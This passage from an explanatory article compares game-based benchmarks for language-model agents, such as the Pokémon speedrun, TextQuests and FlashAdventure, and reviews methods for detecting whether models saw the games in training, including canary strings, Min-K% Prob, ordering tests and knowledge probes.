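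The fastest team to rely on a language model during the race, Anthonys, finished in 1 hour 29 minutes. Its program read the walkable tiles from the game's memory and computed paths across them. Another team, Deepest, chose to plan paths using only tiles that the agent had already seen. The entrants had the same starting point, milestones and clock, but different information. The competition can rank complete systems, but only the organisers' own runs compare models on equal terms.

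### How the winner changes with the measure

Heatz and Deepest swap places when ranked by actions instead of time. Karten and colleagues count one action each time an agent sends button presses to the game.

| Team | Time | Actions | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatz | 40:13 | 1,608 | 1.5 |
| Deepest | 2:04:29 | 649 | 11.5 |

Heatz finished about three times as fast as Deepest but took about two and a half times as many actions. No finisher needed fewer actions than Deepest. Heatz was faster because it spent much less time on each action, as the last column shows. Its small network responded almost at once, while Deepest had to wait for Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about each move. If Deepest had taken the same actions at about 3.7 seconds each, it would have roughly tied with Heatz. A model a little more than three times as fast could have done that without making better decisions.

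The action count is also an imperfect measure of efficiency, because one action can contain many button presses. Deepest had a path-finding tool that could plan a whole walk at once. An agent that sends a 20-tile walk as one action looks more efficient than an agent that sends the same walk as ten actions, although both characters take the same steps. Deepest also had its guidebook, so its low count doesn't show that the agent explored efficiently.

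The organisers' own runs show a milder version of the same reversal. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro but took more actions. On this evidence, someone choosing a model for live use would prefer Flash, while someone studying how well models plan would be more interested in Pro.

### The battling track

In the other half of the PokéAgent Challenge, agents fight each other on Pokémon Showdown, an open-source simulator of the games' battles. Each player brings a team that the opponent cannot fully see. Both players choose a move at the same time, from about nine options, and a battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns. The main score is a rating, like a chess rating, computed from every result between the competing agents. A second score, GXE, estimates how often an agent would beat a randomly chosen opponent.

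Programs built for the task dominated. Teams that had extended the organisers' trained networks took 13 of the 16 places in the final tournaments, and a search program that looks ten or more turns ahead won one of the two formats. Language models did worse, partly because they ran out of time on a clock of 60 to 90 seconds. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with almost unlimited thinking time.

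Karten and colleagues also compared 16 models' battle scores with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.45 and the highest was 0.77, though these figures are uncertain with only 16 models. They call battling "nearly orthogonal" to the benchmarks, meaning almost unrelated, which is a stronger claim than the correlations support. Battling does seem to measure something the benchmarks miss, but models that score well on them still tend to battle better.

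### Does a long game protect against contamination?

Karten and colleagues argue that contamination matters less in Pokémon because the game involves thousands of decisions, and they support this by comparing models of different sizes. In battles without a harness, Gemini 3 Flash had a GXE of 71%, while the small open model Gemma3-1B had 29%. They reason that if the models were relying on Pokémon facts from training, the small model would know those facts too, and the gap would be narrower. But larger models also tend to memorise more of their training data, so a gap like this would be expected from memory as well as from reasoning.

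They also point out that competitive battling keeps changing. Players invent new strategies and the organisers of human competitions change which creatures are allowed, so last year's advice goes out of date. This is a good argument for the battling track, but it doesn't apply to the Emerald race, because that game's map hasn't changed since its release in 2004.

Their experience with wikis is better evidence. An early version of their harness let the agent look up information, but they removed the access because the agent sometimes played worse when it found contradictory advice or followed advice for a different version of the game. This shows that knowledge can be hard to use, but not that it has no value, since an agent with correct and well-organised information might have done better.

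A stronger test is to run the same agent on the same game with and without extra knowledge, as the TextQuests benchmark does. Its 25 games are text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s, including *Zork I* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The player types commands and reads what happens. Infocom also sold hint booklets called InvisiClues, and Phan and colleagues ran each model once with the complete booklets in its context window and once without. Both times, the model received the documents that came in the game's box, since some puzzles cannot be solved without them.

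The booklets answer questions about individual puzzles in stages, from a vague hint to a direct answer, rather than providing a full walkthrough. For example, one entry for *Zork I* explains that the player can turn a bolt on the dam's control panel, then that this requires a wrench, and finally that the panel has to be activated. The agent still has to find the dam and the wrench.

An agent's score for a game is the highest percentage of the game's labelled checkpoints it has completed, and the benchmark averages these scores over all 25 games. Phan and colleagues avoided the games' own points because the designers often awarded them for exploring rather than advancing the plot. The results date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

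| Model | Without hints | With hints | Gain in points | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% | 33.4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 34.1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 14.7 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% | 6.1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 1.1 | 0 |

No model finished any game without hints. With hints, the best models made about twice as much progress or more, over hundreds of dependent steps. Knowing the solutions therefore still matters in a long chain of decisions, which seriously weakens the argument that sequential play protects against contamination.

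The weaker models' results give some support to the other half of the argument. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the same booklets as GPT-5 and gained almost nothing, so knowledge is of little use to an agent that can't act on it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same without hints, but their scores differed by 23 points with hints. Contamination may therefore become a bigger problem as models improve, because stronger models can do more with what they remember.

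The size of the gains suggests that these models could not already recall the hints when they needed them, even though the games are four decades old and players have published solutions to them. A model that could recall the booklets at the right moment would have gained little by reading them. Much of the 2025 score without hints therefore probably did not come from recalling those solutions. The same measurement will be harder to interpret for later models. If the gap between scores with and without hints closes, the models may have become better at exploring, or they may have learned the hints.

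Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, give a general rule for such cases. A score is evidence of an ability only if the agent needed that ability to succeed. They measure the effect of a shortcut by subtracting the score an agent gets without it from the score it gets with it:

G = S(with the shortcut) − S(without the shortcut)

In one of their examples, an agent had to construct an efficient sorting procedure. It submitted the best answer, which was already public, and the grader awarded full marks even though the log contained no sign of an independent search. In a game, the agent would still have to carry out every move, but if it already knew the route, its score would be a poor measure of how well it searches.

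For GPT-5 in TextQuests, G is 33.4 points. This is an estimate of how far the score without hints could rise if a similar model learned the booklets in training and used them equally well. It does not imply an error in the published score, because Phan and colleagues supplied the hints openly. A memorised walkthrough could have a larger effect, because it also gives the order of events and the route between them, or a smaller one, because a model may find it easier to use text in its context than text it only partly remembers.

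### Other collections of games

TextQuests has no pictures, so it does not test whether an agent can find a door on a screen. *FlashAdventure* gives the agent only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Its 34 games are free browser adventures, such as detective stories and room escapes, that a person can finish in an hour or two. When the researchers checked this with 13 people, the players finished 97.1% of their games, in 26 minutes and 1,142 steps on average.

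The games were chosen to test what *FlashAdventure* calls the observation-behavior gap, the delay between seeing a clue and being able to use it. A player might pick up an object in one room and find a use for it several rooms later. In the human recordings, the delay averaged about 251 steps. Agents struggled to complete whole stories, which *FlashAdventure* attributes to weak planning, poor perception of unusual screens and a lack of lateral thinking. Agents reached more milestones with a harness that collected clues in a separate memory and then matched them with things the agent had seen, but they still fell well short of the human players.

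Scoring 34 different games by hand would take a long time, so the researchers had another AI agent do it. After a run ends, Claude 3.7 Sonnet takes over the game and checks a list of its milestones, for instance by opening the character's notebook to count the suspects found. It agreed with human judges in 94% of 300 sampled runs, but was less reliable when it had to count several items at once.

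Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose variety over length in *Orak*. Its 12 games include Street Fighter III, Ace Attorney, StarCraft II and Stardew Valley, and each has its own measure of success. In Pokémon Red, the agent tries to beat the first gym leader and is scored on how many of 12 story events it triggers. In the farming game Stardew Valley, the score is the profit after 13 in-game days. Other tasks are much shorter, such as solving only the first stage of the puzzle game Baba Is You.

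Orak simplifies many of the games. In Super Mario, Mario runs to the right on his own, and the model reads a list of the positions of obstacles and enemies, then chooses only how high he jumps. This makes it easier to compare how models make decisions, but the results are weak evidence of whether they could play from the screen image. Park and colleagues tested 15 models and found that images helped them little. Commercial models did much better than open ones and gained more from harnesses that added planning and reflection.

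Park and colleagues publish recordings of successful play in all 12 Orak games, so that others can train smaller models to play. The recordings are useful for building agents, but they make later scores harder to interpret, because a model trained on them is no longer new to the games. An evaluator using Orak to test generalisation has to know whether the model was trained on the recordings.

A fixed interface can also contain errors, which affect every agent that uses it. During a public Orak competition in January 2026, entrants on the forum of the contest site AIcrowd discussed a possibly broken Pokémon map and reported that Mario's coordinates gradually drifted away from his real position. An agent that receives the wrong position can jump at the wrong time even if its planning is sound.

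The BALROG benchmark (Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) is older and uses six environments that researchers already knew well. They range from simple grid worlds to NetHack, a dungeon game that can take people years to master. BALROG scores progress in each environment from 0 to 100 and averages the results. The best models of 2024 earned about a third of the available points overall and less than 2% in NetHack. The average can therefore rise considerably with almost no progress in NetHack, the longest and hardest game.

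### Finished games and partial progress

The simplest score is the share of games an agent finishes. It's hard to dispute, but it can't distinguish between weak agents. In TextQuests without hints, every model from GPT-5 down to the smallest would have scored zero. Counting milestones distinguishes these models and shows where each one stopped.

A milestone score depends on how the game is divided into milestones. The 27 story games in *FlashAdventure* that use milestones have between four and twelve each, so one milestone is worth from about 8 to 25 percentage points, regardless of its difficulty. An agent that scores 50% may have completed the easy half of a game and have no chance of completing the rest.

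Scores also depend on how a benchmark credits progress. When FlashAdventure's judge checks a list of milestones in order, it stops at the first one the agent missed, so any later milestones the agent reached earn nothing. TextQuests scores the best point an agent reached, so the agent keeps its score even if it then ruins its game. This method measures how far an agent can get, but not how often it would have lost its progress in ordinary play.

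TextQuests lets the agent return to any earlier step with a single command, much as people save a game before trying something risky. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 10 points higher with this feature than without it, while the weaker Grok 3 Mini gained about 6. These agents made mistakes they could not have repaired inside the game, so a score earned with restores is a weaker measure of their reliability.

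### Clocks, step limits and budgets

Most of the well-known Pokémon harnesses pause the game while the model thinks. In the Emerald race the game keeps running, so slow reasoning loses time, and in a game with moving enemies it can also get the character killed. VideoGameBench (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of ten games from the 1990s, tested both conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, completed 0.48% of the benchmark in real time and 1.6% of a smaller version that paused the game for each decision. The smaller version also had a different selection of games, so the pause may not explain the whole difference. Even with unlimited time to think, the model barely got past the openings, so slow responses were not its main problem.

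Pausing the game is better for testing whether a model can plan, while real-time play is better for testing whether an agent could work in a setting that keeps changing while it decides what to do. Faster hardware alone can raise a model's real-time score.

Nearly every benchmark also limits the number of steps. Phan and colleagues stop TextQuests after 500 because longer runs added little. Some agents that looked stuck were still making slow progress, however. When the runs continued to 800 steps without hints, GPT-5's score rose from 37.8% to 41.2%, and the much weaker GPT-5 mini's rose from 15.9% to 21.1%, an increase of about a third.

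FlashAdventure's limit is stricter. It typically stops an agent after 1,000 steps, while the human players needed 1,142 on average. If both counts treat clicks the same way, many successful human games would have failed under the agents' limit. The comparison with people therefore partly measures speed, and it may make the agents look somewhat worse at solving the stories than they are.

Step limits also affect measures other than progress. TextQuests adds up the severity of an agent's harmful acts, such as violence toward other characters. The Center for AI Safety uses this harm score in its public comparison of how safely models behave, as its newsletter *AISN #66* explains. Without hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro's harm score rose from 15.9 at 500 steps to 39.8 at 800, while its progress rose by only about two points. An agent can therefore look safer because the evaluator stopped it earlier. Phan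 and colleagues recommend dividing harm by the number of steps when runs differ in length.

A spending limit penalizes slow, careful reasoning. Entropic Thoughts' *Updated LLM Benchmark (Gemini 3 Flash)* gave each model a fixed budget of $0.15 to get as far as possible in nine text adventures, which favors cheaper models because they can afford more attempts or more steps. The advantage could be large. In Karten and colleagues' battles, GPT-5.2 wrote about 4,270 tokens per turn and cost $1.25 per battle, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 54 and cost less than 7 cents. An evaluator could therefore run about 19 battles with Gemini for the price of one with GPT-5.2, and Gemini also had the higher GXE.

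The same blog grades each game on a curve, with 1.0 for the model that gets furthest and 0.0 for one that makes no progress. This puts easy and hard games on a common scale, but a model's grade can fall when a stronger competitor joins, even if it plays as well as before. Measuring progress over the years therefore requires recalculating all the scores together.

The table sets out the main rules side by side.

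| Benchmark | Material | Main score | Limit or clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| PokéAgent speedrun | opening of Pokémon Emerald | milestones out of 15, then time | game runs in real time |
| TextQuests | 25 text adventures | best share of checkpoints reached | 500 steps |
| FlashAdventure | 34 browser adventures | games finished, share of milestones | typically 1,000 steps |
| Orak | 12 games in six genres | a separate measure for each game | a step limit for each game |
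| BALROG | six research environments | average progress | varies by environment |
| VideoGameBench | ten games from the 1990s | share of the game completed | real time, with a paused version |

### How many runs are enough?

An agent plays the same game differently each time because a language model's output is partly random, games have random events, and one early accident can change the rest of the run. Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest Emerald run took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same harness and route, so either run alone would have been a very poor guide to the other.

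Suppose an agent finishes a game in half of all attempts, and an evaluator wants to measure that rate. The typical error in the measured rate, called the standard error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of runs. For this agent, it is 50 percentage points after one run, 22 after five and 11 after 20. To halve the error, the evaluator needs four times as many runs.

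The evaluator sees only the results, and has to work backwards from them to a range of plausible success rates. These are the usual 95% ranges for results close to what such an agent would produce:

| Runs | Result | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 finished | 2.5% to 100% |
| 5 | 3 finished | 15% to 95% |
| 20 | 10 finished | 27% to 73% |

(The lower end for a single success is 2.5% here, and not the 5% given for the Minecraft run, because a two-sided range divides its margin of error between both ends.)

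One run rules out almost nothing. Five runs are compatible with both an agent that usually fails and one that nearly always succeeds. There is a 6% chance that all five will have the same outcome, which would make the agent appear to always succeed or always fail. Twenty runs can show that the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, but they leave a 46-point range for its success rate.

Comparing two agents is harder, because both measurements are uncertain. If one agent finishes 50% of the time and another 70%, 20 runs of each will usually not be enough to show a difference. With about 45 runs of each, the chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard is still only about 50%. That many runs is practical for a short battle, but not for a whole Pokémon game that takes days.

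Milestones help with this problem too. A score that allows partial credit never varies more than a pass-or-fail score with the same average, and it usually varies less, so an evaluator can learn more from the same number of runs. Averaging over many games also reduces the effect of luck. TextQuests' single run per condition is easier to defend because each score combines 25 games, but a difference of one or two points between models in its ranking still means very little.

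Repeated runs can also test whether an agent learns from experience, if it can carry notes from one run to the next. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, published a test built on the board game Earthborne Rangers, in which an agent plays the same opening 10 or 30 times. The agent has the rulebook, the card list and the map, and is told to do as well as possible in the last fifth of its attempts. An expert human scores 20 out of 21. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all scored far below that and showed very little sign of improving. A person may need dozens of games to master the game, so 10 attempts give little time to learn, but 30 should have been enough for some improvement to appear.

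That test also shows how a reporting rule can raise a score. Until about September 2026, Epoch AI ran each model with two settings for how much history it kept before summarising, and reported the better result. The group now uses one setting for most models, with an exception for Anthropic's Claude Fable series, but still reports the better result for older runs. Choosing the better of two results favours lucky runs even when the settings make no difference. For example, an agent that finishes a game half the time will finish it at least once in two attempts 75% of the time.

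## Tests for what a model already knows about a game

TextQuests measured how much a hint booklet helped by running the same model with and without it. Evaluators can't remove a walkthrough from a trained model, so they can't measure the effect of knowledge from training in the same way. Instead, they look for signs that the game appeared in the model's training data. They can search that data, examine the probabilities the model assigns to published text, question the model, compare its answers with a published script, or read its reasoning.

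Some of these methods test whether a particular document was in the training data, while others test whether the model has learned a fact from any source. The second kind matters more for a famous game, because thousands of players have described the same rooms and puzzles in different words.

### Searching the training data

The most direct method is an overlap search. An evaluator cuts the text of a test into short runs of perhaps a dozen words and searches the training data for the same runs. A long match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is good evidence that the training data included the text. But usually only the developer has the training data. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* that developers have become reluctant to disclose what their data contain.

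The search also misses anything that doesn't repeat the exact words, such as a Pokémon guide translated into Chinese or a video of a whole playthrough. Even without these gaps, the result would be uninformative for the best-known games. Pokémon guides are almost certainly in the training data, and a count of matches doesn't show how much of them the model retained.

*OmniGameArena* used a version of the search that needs no access to training data. Before release, it searched the web for the exact names of its new games and for phrases from the tasks, rules and scoring, to leave out anything already public. Finding no matches rules out existing copies of those words but not similar games under other names, and the result goes out of date once somebody publishes a walkthrough.

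A *canary string* is a long random code that the builders of a benchmark put in every file they publish. Developers can then leave any file containing the code out of their training data. Outsiders can give a model the first part of the code and ask for the rest. If the model completes it correctly, its training data must have included the code, which is too long and random to guess.

A canary string works only if the code stays with the text, and someone who copies a puzzle into a forum post will usually leave out the code. A model may also reproduce the code after training only on a page about the benchmark, or fail to reproduce a code that appeared once in its training data. Adding a canary string is still an easy precaution for a new benchmark. It is decades too late for commercial games such as Pokémon Red, since neither the game nor the guides that players wrote for it contain one.

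### Tests based on word probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities than new text, so an outsider who can see these probabilities may be able to tell the two apart without the training data. Shi and colleagues built a test called Min-K% Prob on this idea. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a familiar text contains fewer of them. The test therefore ignores most of the text and averages the log-probabilities of its least likely tokens:

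Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues tried several values of k and chose 20.

For example, the sentence "The guard wants a drink before he opens the gate" has ten words. If each word is one token and k is 20, only the two least likely words count. A model that was not trained on the sentence might give "guard" a probability of 5% and "drink" 2%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −3.0 and −3.9, so the score, which is their average, is about −3.5. A model trained on the sentence many times might give the same words 20% and 30%, for a score of about −1.4. An evaluator who set the threshold at −2.5 would conclude that the second model had been trained on the sentence.

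Real texts are much harder to separate. Shi and colleagues tested five open models on 394 Wikipedia pages about events from 2023 onward, which the models could not have seen, and 394 pages about older events. Given one page of each kind, the test scored the older page higher about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing. On 512-word excerpts from books, the test's figure for GPT-3 was 88%. Longer texts and larger models made detection easier, while larger training sets and rarer texts made it harder.

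Even the 72% may overstate how well the method works. The familiar pages described older events than the unfamiliar ones, so the models may have found the new pages unlikely because of their names and dates. The score was also almost as high when ChatGPT had reworded the pages. This could help with games, whose guides repeat the same facts in different words, but a high score doesn't show which document a model was trained on.

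Later work found more problems. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) reports that scores based on likelihood do not reliably separate seen from unseen text. According to *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026), the results of Min-K% Prob vary with the length of the text and are unstable for short texts. A revised version, Min-K%++, compares each token's probability with those of the other tokens the model could have produced at that point. A word with a probability of 5% then counts as surprising if the model gave another word nearly all the remaining probability, but as ordinary if the probability was spread over dozens of words. Newer methods such as the one in *Gap-K%* (2026) still need the model's token probabilities.

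A probability is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *TMGBench* (2024), a set of text problems from game theory, used perplexity to argue that its material was uncontaminated. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is for a model. A value of 8 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step. Open models had values of 8 to 10 on the short problems and 3 to 6 on longer story versions. *TMGBench* treats both ranges as reasonable. But the stories came from templates, which make text predictable even to a model that hasn't seen it, so it's unclear how low a value would have to be to suggest contamination.

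Oren and colleagues proposed a test that does not need such a threshold. It checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than to random shuffles of the same items. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a programming benchmark, cites the test as a way to prove contamination in models that outsiders cannot inspect.

For example, four independent quiz questions can appear in 24 orders. A model that was not trained on the file should not favour the published order. The evaluator calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole text in each order. The chance that the published order comes out likeliest by luck is 1 in 24, or about 4%. For a longer list, the evaluator uses a sample of shuffles. The chance that the published order beats all of 999 random shuffles by luck is 1 in 1,000. The evaluator therefore knows how often the test will raise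 a false alarm, but the test can easily miss a model that was trained on the questions separately or in another order.

This test does not suit walkthroughs, because their order is not arbitrary. Even a model that had never read one would assign a higher probability to a text in which the first town comes before the final battle. Companies that sell access to closed models usually don't report the probability of a text that the user supplies, so outsiders can't run either test on the models that finish long games. Even if they could, the tests would cover only text, and much of what a player needs to know about a game is visual.

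*lmgame-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of six well-known games, used an ordering test that works with pictures and closed models. The researchers shuffled the first ten frames of level 1-1 of Super Mario Bros. and asked six models to restore the original order, 15 times each. The best model, o3, was 31% accurate, compared with 9% for random answers. The models mostly got the first and last frames right.

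Models that restored the order of the frames better also tended to rank higher as players, with a correlation of about 0.71. *lmgame-Bench* notes that this is not statistically significant and calls visual contamination negligible. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The test could also suggest contamination where there is none, because a model can sort some frames correctly just by seeing how far Mario has moved.

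### Questions and screenshots

The simplest test is a *knowledge probe*, a question or screenshot that an evaluator gives a model when it isn't playing the game. Probes work on closed models and can detect knowledge from any source, including video.

The results of quizzing a model about a game depend heavily on the questions. *FlashAdventure* asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten questions about five games. One question asked for the combination to a padlock in an escape game, and neither model gave the correct answer, 6428. A correct answer would have been very strong evidence that the model had seen the solution, because a guess has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

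The three questions on which GPT-4o showed signs of contamination had answers that were easier to guess. One asked what colour a tent was, whether the player could enter it, and what was inside. That question reveals that there is a tent and suggests that something is inside. Another asked what to do on the main street in a Sherlock Holmes game. GPT-4o mentioned a boy and a newspaper, but suggested buying the paper in a shop instead of getting it from the boy. A boy with newspapers is a reasonable guess for a street in a Sherlock Holmes story. The third question was about going to work in a dating game, and part of the expected answer was that the player earns money.

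GPT-4o may have seen guides to these games, but its partly correct answers are weak evidence that it has. Asking people who have never played the games the same questions would show how much anyone can guess.

Claude's score of zero is hard to interpret for a different reason. Someone who had finished the game might not know which scene some of the questions are about. One is about what the player should do at "the barrels on the board", and another is about where the bee is in the same scene. Even with ten clear questions, a model that could answer 26% of such questions would miss all ten about one time in twenty.

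Testing a model with screenshots avoids giving away the answer in the question. *OmniGameArena* showed a model (the paper's example is Gemini) screenshots from its own new games and from three older collections, *BALROG* (2024), *lmgame-Bench* and *Orak*, and asked it to name each game and describe its rules.

| Collection | Games | Named correctly | Rules described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BALROG* | 6 | 67% | 100% |
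| *lmgame-Bench* | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Orak | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| *OmniGameArena* | 12 | 0% | 50% |

The correct names are good evidence that the model had been exposed to the older games. Its 0% on naming the new games adds little, since no model could know unpublished names. The most useful result is that the model correctly described the rules of 50% of the new games without having seen them before, presumably by working them out from the picture. Some of its 100% on the older games' rules must therefore also come from inference.

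A model may also recognise a game without knowing how to finish it. Many people can name Super Mario Bros. from a picture but could not describe any of its levels. A screenshot probe would be more informative if the model had to describe something outside the picture, such as what lies behind a closed door.

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, used a similar idea on sets of questions about long documents. They asked the questions without the documents, and GPT-4o still gave the exact answer to 35% of the questions in one set and 41% in another. They also rewrote questions so that the original answer should no longer be right. On one set, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time.

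This shows that a model can answer without the evidence, but not whether it learned the answer from the benchmark or from elsewhere.

Fang and colleagues also used a less reliable check, in which they reworded questions without changing the meaning and treated a fall in the score as a sign of memorisation. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 83% to 50% on one set of questions, but Phi-4's rose from 63% to 80% on the same set. Rewording can evidently make questions easier or harder for reasons unrelated to memory, so an evaluator who rewords a probe can't attribute every change in the answers to contamination.

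### Comparing a model's answers with the published script

A text-heavy game allows a finer test than marking answers right or wrong. In Ace Attorney, the player is a defence lawyer who questions witnesses and presents evidence that contradicts them. Fans have put transcripts of the game online. *lmgame-Bench* asked 11 models to write out the evidence and cross-examinations from the first two cases, then measured how closely their text matched the real scripts.

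They used Sentence-BERT, a program that converts passages into lists of numbers and compares them for similarity of meaning. A perfect match scores 1, so the highest possible total for the two cases is 2. The real scripts of the two cases scored about 0.6 against each other, because they share a style and a setting. A model that had only the general manner of the game right might therefore total about 1.2. These are six of the 11 results:

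| Model | Similarity to the scripts | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.66 | 6 |
| o1 | 1.65 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.54 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.22 | 0 |

Across all 11 models, the correlation between similarity and game score was 0.77, which is unlikely to be due to chance. *lmgame-Bench* concludes that memorised scripts account for part of the high scores. This is plausible, but as with the Pokémon battle scores, stronger models may do better through reasoning as well as memory, and the correlation can't separate the two. In one exception to the trend, o1 scored more than four times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though they matched the scripts almost equally well.

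The researchers then tried to make memory of the game less useful. They replaced the names of characters and items with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", and reworded the background and the key contradictions. They also told the models to forget what they knew of the game, to explain the causes and evidence behind each action, and to judge whether they were acting from memory or reasoning.

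In a group of six models, the correlation between similarity and score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer significant. *lmgame-Bench* says that it "disappears", which is too strong, because 0.62 is still sizeable. With only six models, the plausible range runs from about −0.4 to 0.95. That range includes the original 0.87, so the results can't establish that the correlation fell. Hu, Huo and colleagues are more cautious in *Lmgame Bench*, a set of conference slides on the same work, where they write that the correlation drops, which suggests less memorisation.

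Even if the drop is real, its cause is uncertain, because the researchers changed both the text and the instructions. Making a model explain each action might improve its play regardless of what it remembers. As a further check, they had o3 grade the models' reasoning, and its grades closely followed the new ranking. But o3 was also one of the six players, so an independent judge would have been more convincing. Changing only the names would have been a cleaner experiment and a first step toward an altered game.

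The same measure worked less well on Super Mario Bros. Five models described level 1-1 in 18 steps, and their descriptions scored between 0.64 and 0.75 for similarity to one from a fan wiki. The wiki's descriptions of levels 1-1 and 1-2, which have different layouts, scored 0.84 against each other. *lmgame-Bench* takes the models' lower scores as a sign that they had not memorised the layout.

The details of o3's description support this. It put a pair of pipes with a biting plant where the wiki has three pipes with small walking enemies between them. The similarity scores are weaker evidence, because the measure hardly distinguishes one level from another. o3's description of level 1-1 scored 0.753 against the real 1-1 and 0.749 against the real 1-2. Platform levels differ mostly in where things are placed, and a comparison of overall meaning can miss a pipe in the wrong place.

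*lmgame-Bench* did not test its other four games, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for contamination, on the grounds that they have too many possible positions for much overlap with training data. The number of positions makes it unlikely that a model has memorised a particular one in 2048, but a model could still have learned the standard strategy of keeping the largest tile in a corner. This matters less in this benchmark because the prompts for 2048 give every model the same advice.

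### Clues in a model's reasoning

A model's output sometimes shows prior knowledge that the prompt didn't ask about. The best-documented case comes from the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The organisers' harness sends the grids to a model as plain numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, as in ARC's colour code.

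The number 3 has no natural link to green. Even a model that knew the ten ARC colours, but not which number stood for which, would have only a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both colours correctly. *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that ARC data are so well represented in the model that it recognised the puzzles from the format of the numbers alone.

This doesn't mean that Gemini had seen the answers, because the organisers score models on private tasks, separate from the 400 they publish so that people can learn the format. They worry that the public and private tasks may be too similar, so that a model trained on many public ones has an advantage on the private ones. They believe this is happening, but they can't tell whether it is accidental or intentional, or how much it raises the scores.

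Long games offer many more chances to find such clues. Fable 5's plan to fetch Oak's Parcel, written well before the item appeared in FireRed, is the same kind of evidence. This evidence has an advantage over a quiz because the log shows when the model used the fact and what it did next. An evaluator could go through a log and mark every correct statement about something the agent had not yet seen.

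Some of a model's correct predictions about a game would be lucky guesses, especially if the game follows the conventions of its genre, so the evaluator would have to count the wrong predictions too. A model that correctly predicts one item after dozens of wrong guesses gives much weaker evidence of prior knowledge than one that is right every time. A log with no signs of prior knowledge is weak evidence that the model has none, because a model can act on what it knows without writing it down, and some companies show users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

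### Knowing without doing

A model may pass a knowledge probe and still not use that knowledge when it plays. *BALROG* calls this the "knowing-doing" gap and found it in NetHack. Models from 2024 often walked out of the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game. The same models answered correctly when researchers asked them, in a separate conversation, what would happen if a player left. The models also knew that rotten food can be deadly, yet eating it was still a common cause of death.

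One explanation is that asking a model about the consequences of leaving the dungeon hints that leaving may be dangerous. During play, the model sees a staircase and a long list of possible actions, and nothing prompts it to recall the warning. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some models died from overeating even though their instructions advised against it.

The slides by Hu, Huo and colleagues describe a different cause in Super Mario Bros. A model correctly explained that Mario had to keep his speed and height to clear a pipe, then chose the wrong length for the jump. The harness sent only one picture after each action ended, so the model could not see how high Mario had been mid-jump. A walkthrough would not have helped much, because the model already had the right plan but lacked the control and feedback to carry it out.

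The size of the gap depends on the puzzle as well as the model. *FlashAdventure* tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints from walkthroughs while it played. In the Sherlock Holmes game, the agent reached one of six milestones in 1,000 turns without hints, and all six in 758 turns with them. The hints were direct instructions, such as to go to a certain street and talk to the newspaper seller. In an office escape game, the agent did not reach the first milestone even with hints. It had to read a pattern from books on a shelf and click the matching pattern on a computer, and it could not do this reliably even when told what to look for.

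These are only two games, but the same amount of walkthrough knowledge could account for almost all the progress in one and none in the other. Contamination is therefore likely to raise scores most in games where the main difficulty is finding out where to go and what to do, and least in games where the main difficulty is perception or timing.

The gap has probably narrowed since 2024, but the Gemini 4 agents' slow response to the dragon's crystals in Minecraft suggests that it hasn't closed. Because the gap changes from one model to the next, an evaluator can't measure it once and use the result to correct every later score.

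### From exposure to the score

A positive probe result shows that a model has probably seen the game, or something very like it, but doesn't show how much that knowledge raised its score. The model might have found the same answer by exploring, or failed to use what it knew. A negative result may mean that the model knows nothing about the game, or only that the evaluator asked a poor question. It also covers only the facts in the question, so a model that doesn't know a padlock's combination may still know which room the padlock is in.

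Comparing a model's answers with its actions for each fact can help show how prior knowledge affects its score. *FlashAdventure* allows this comparison on a very small scale, because its graders noted whether each agent acted correctly when it reached the situation in a question. GPT-4o reached seven of the ten situations. It acted correctly in two of the three where its answers had shown some knowledge, and in three of the four where they had shown none. Claude answered none of the questions correctly but acted correctly in four of the seven situations it reached.

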